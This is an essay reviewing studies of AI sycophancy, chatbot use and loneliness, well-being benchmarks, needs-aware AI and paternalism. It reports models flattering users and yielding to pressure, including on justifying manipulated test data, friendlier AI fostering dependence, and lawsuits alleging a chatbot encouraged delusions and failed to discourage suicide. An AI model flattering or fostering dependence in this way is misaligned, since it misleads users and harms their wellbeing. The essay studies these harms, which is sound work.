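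*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in conversations with a simulated user, who sent five messages and often pushed for a particular answer. In one scenario, the user is anxious about a performance review and wants to justify manipulating test data. When the user kept pressing, the models tended to give in. The test probably overstates how often they would do so in ordinary use, because the researchers built each scenario twice and, where they could, kept a version that another model had already failed.

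The models may have learned some of this flattery before anyone trained them on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Even before learning from example answers, the models gave up correct answers under pressure in 59% to 78% of cases. Training on people's preferences increased flattery in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

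This is good evidence that approval ratings don't cause all of the flattery, at least in small models. But developers also choose the example answers, and some of those answers may come from older models that had already learned to please people. Either way, a developer who only improved the ratings would probably leave most of the flattery in place.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI were less willing to repair it than people who used a more balanced one. The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Yet people trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

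Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people. By the end of a three-week study, users were nearly as likely to take personal problems to a flattering AI as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. When people could choose between styles of AI, most chose the flattering one because it made them feel understood. Three weeks is too short to show that anyone lost a friend, but this is probably the best evidence that present AI systems serve only wants, since people preferred the system that made their other relationships less satisfying.

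*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested supported users more than it opposed them, but that making chatbots even more flattering did not push people towards more extreme choices. Flattery has grown little since 2024, but friendliness has increased more. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they sought a relationship with the user, and the average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

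### Trials of chatbot use

In one of the first large trials, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of topic. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

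The people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier by the end of the study, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely they had been at the start. They also saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk to it, so the result doesn't show that longer conversations cause loneliness. A bad month, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

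The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues gives better evidence of cause because it randomly assigned how friendly each person's AI was. Friendlier versions made people feel better straight after a conversation, but after a month they had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. They did make people sadder about parting from the AI and more interested in having an AI companion in future.

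About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if they also talked about emotional subjects. The pattern is still much less severe than clinical addiction.

In a more recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT every day, mostly for practical tasks. They asked half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the others for one day, and blocked 36 services with a browser extension.

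The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person and didn't work noticeably longer hours. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked an AI. Two weeks after the trial they were still less lonely, and they felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Their mood and general well-being hardly changed.

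The effect is small and the evidence for it isn't very strong. Participants knew how long they had to give up AI and reported their own loneliness, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others. If the money explained the result, it should have improved their mood too, but their mood didn't improve.

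If the effect is real, it is evidence against the view, held by some companies, that companion apps are the only problem. Hardly any of these users were looking for a substitute friend. A user who wanted a recipe, for example, got one without phoning their mother, and might never have thought of that call as something they needed.

Longer studies are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, but only 439 of them answered the second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The study did not assign people to use the service, so other changes in their lives could explain the link.

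An AI designed to improve well-being can help people. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial at several universities. By the sixth week, students who used the system had more positive feelings than the control group by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but it fell faster among students with the AI, who also felt a greater sense of belonging. The effect on positive feelings is larger than most of the harms in the other trials, although none of these studies lasted long enough to compare permanent benefits with permanent harms.

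### Rare harms and the lawsuits

Average results can hide severe harm to a few people. If an AI seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 participants would most likely include no cases (the expected number is about 0.2). Among a billion users, 100,000 would be seriously harmed.

Yang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI that followed a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. According to Tech Policy Press, eight American state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

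These are allegations, and only some of them are relevant to whether AI systems serve wants rather than needs. A chatbot that confirms a man's belief that his neighbours are spying on him gives him something he wants but leaves him in more danger. Dangerous medical advice is usually just a mistake, and it doesn't serve the person's wants either, because they wanted to get better.

### What benchmarks of well-being miss

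Companies could try to catch these problems before releasing a model by testing its effect on well-being. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced a benchmark with seven categories, including close relationships, meaning and purpose, health, and faith and spirituality. It set 90 out of 100 as the standard for strong alignment, and no model reached that score in every category. Newer models may do better, but a high score would be hard to interpret, because a model could give a lonely man perfect advice about ringing a friend and he could still talk to it every evening and never ring anyone.

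*Positive Alignment* similarly criticizes tests that ask one question at a time, and recommends following users for months. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) goes further than the earlier benchmark by letting experts add measures to a shared platform. The platform draws partly on Ryan and Deci's three psychological needs, and the paper acknowledges that no list of human outcomes can be definitive.

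Timing would still be a problem even if developers measured the right things. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out that well-being changes slowly while developers optimise AI quickly. If a company updates its model every month and loneliness takes a year to respond, the company may release a dozen versions before it learns how the first one affected users' loneliness. It would also struggle to separate the model's effects from those of a divorce or a new job.

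Pulipaka and colleagues argue that some flattery tests also penalise good behaviour, because they mark a model down for showing any sympathy. If a man says his friends humiliated him for believing the Earth is flat, a good answer sympathises with him about the humiliation while making clear that the Earth isn't flat. When the researchers told models to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold and dismissive, so a company that trained only against flattery could make its AI worse at supporting people.

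### How needs-aware AI would work

*Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (Watkins and Human, 2022) argues that developers should treat needs as a separate thing for AI systems to identify and measure. One definition it mentions describes a need as the gap between what a person has achieved and what they are trying to achieve. *Needs and Artificial Intelligence* (Human and Watkins, 2022) also distinguishes needs from their satisfiers, the things that meet them, and describes most current AI as "needs-blind".

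Suppose a student with an essay due asks for a plan to stay awake for the next three nights. An ordinary assistant might suggest coffee and cold showers. A needs-aware assistant would estimate how much sleep she is missing, perhaps getting four hours a night when she needs seven, and look for ways to help her get more, such as asking for an extension on the essay. A week later, it could check whether she was sleeping more.

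The assistant might also be wrong. If the student has a newborn baby, she knows she needs sleep and wants help staying awake in lectures. Human and Watkins raise the possibility that a system watching someone from outside sees one need while the person experiences another, but they don't say whose judgment should prevail.

They do suggest a more precise way to test whether something meets a need, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "probability of necessity". This is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a particular cause. Suppose 100 lonely people use a companion app and feel better after a month, but 80 of them would have felt better anyway. The probability that the app was necessary for the improvement is then 20%. A system that only looked for patterns in its users' behaviour could easily attribute all 100 improvements to the app.

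Watkins and Human acknowledge that most of the work remains to be done, and they warn that whoever defines needs gains power. An AI that decides what a patient needs has much more power than one that lists the available treatments. Such an AI may also serve its owner's interests. For example, the owner of a companion app would benefit if its AI decided that lonely people need more time with their companions.

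### Positive alignment and the charge of paternalism

*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposes AI that remains safe while actively helping people to flourish. It tries to resolve who decides what flourishing means by leaving that choice to each user. A user might ask an assistant to remember that she wants to learn Spanish, and to have her attempt each sentence before it translates. The assistant would have succeeded if she needed it less each month. Another user could choose an assistant that simply translates.

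The paper distinguishes guidance that a user has agreed to from goals that a company imposes. This answers the charge of paternalism fairly well for adults who know what they want in the long run, but less well when a person disagrees with their earlier self. For example, a man who gambles might ask his assistant to keep him off betting sites, then tell it at two in the morning to let him on. If the assistant obeys, the earlier agreement was useless, but if it refuses, it overrules an adult about his own money. He could have agreed in advance that any change would take effect only after 24 hours, which would protect him from an impulse without binding him permanently.

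Mistakes are a further reason for restraint. Suppose 2% of requests would seriously harm the user, and an AI detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 490, so 73% of its warnings are mistaken. Responding to each warning with one polite question briefly annoys 490 people and may help 180, while refusing every time denies 490 people something harmless. An assistant should therefore usually ask before it refuses, and refuse only when the harm would be grave and hard to undo.

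| Safeguard | How it would work | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consent that users can withdraw | The user chooses which long-term goals the assistant should protect | Children and people in a crisis may be unable to give real consent |
| Questions before refusals | The assistant asks whether the user has thought about a likely harm | Frequent questions become nagging, and users stop reading them |
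| Stated reasons | The assistant names the need it thinks is at stake and its evidence | A persuasive AI can give reasons and still manipulate people |
| Choice between assistants | Users can switch to one that follows a different idea of the good life | People may choose whichever one flatters them most |
| Independent studies | Outside researchers follow users for months and publish the results | Companies may refuse to share data, and the results arrive late |

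An assistant that always gives people what they like at the moment still influences them, though critics of paternalism sometimes write as if it were neutral. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a friendlier AI increased people's desire for AI companions, so such an AI would help create some of the wants it later satisfies.

### Whether kinder developers would solve the problem

The test from the beginning, replacing the principal with somebody who wants everyone's needs met, gives a mixed result here. Much of this neglect depends on what developers value. Kirk and colleagues made the friendlier and colder versions from the same model, and the university trial shows that an AI designed to improve well-being can do so. A developer who cared about users' friendships could therefore do much better than one who cared only about how often users came back.

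Competition limits how much a developer's good intentions help. If most people prefer an AI that flatters them, a company whose AI stops doing so may lose users to a competitor whose AI still does. Developers also need good measurements. Zhao and colleagues found the effect on loneliness among people who used AI mostly for ordinary tasks, where a well-meaning developer could easily have missed it.

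### Why chatbots tell us little about survival

This evidence is only weakly relevant to whether AI would leave people without food or air. A superintelligence indifferent to people could destroy them whether or not today's chatbots made anyone lonely. Wages could fall below subsistence even if every assistant were wise and honest, because that argument depends on the price of machines and land. The selection argument concerns machines that maintain and copy themselves, which chatbots don't do.

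Users can also close a chatbot, and they don't depend on it for food. Researchers can run a two-week experiment in living without AI only because people can still manage without it. The same experiment wouldn't be possible if an AI controlled the farms.

Flattery is slightly relevant to the worry that training would give a superintelligence the wrong goal, because it shows that developers can aim for helpfulness and get something a little different, even with systems they can test and correct. But a flattering model has usually learned to overvalue the user's approval, which is very different from giving the user's life no weight.
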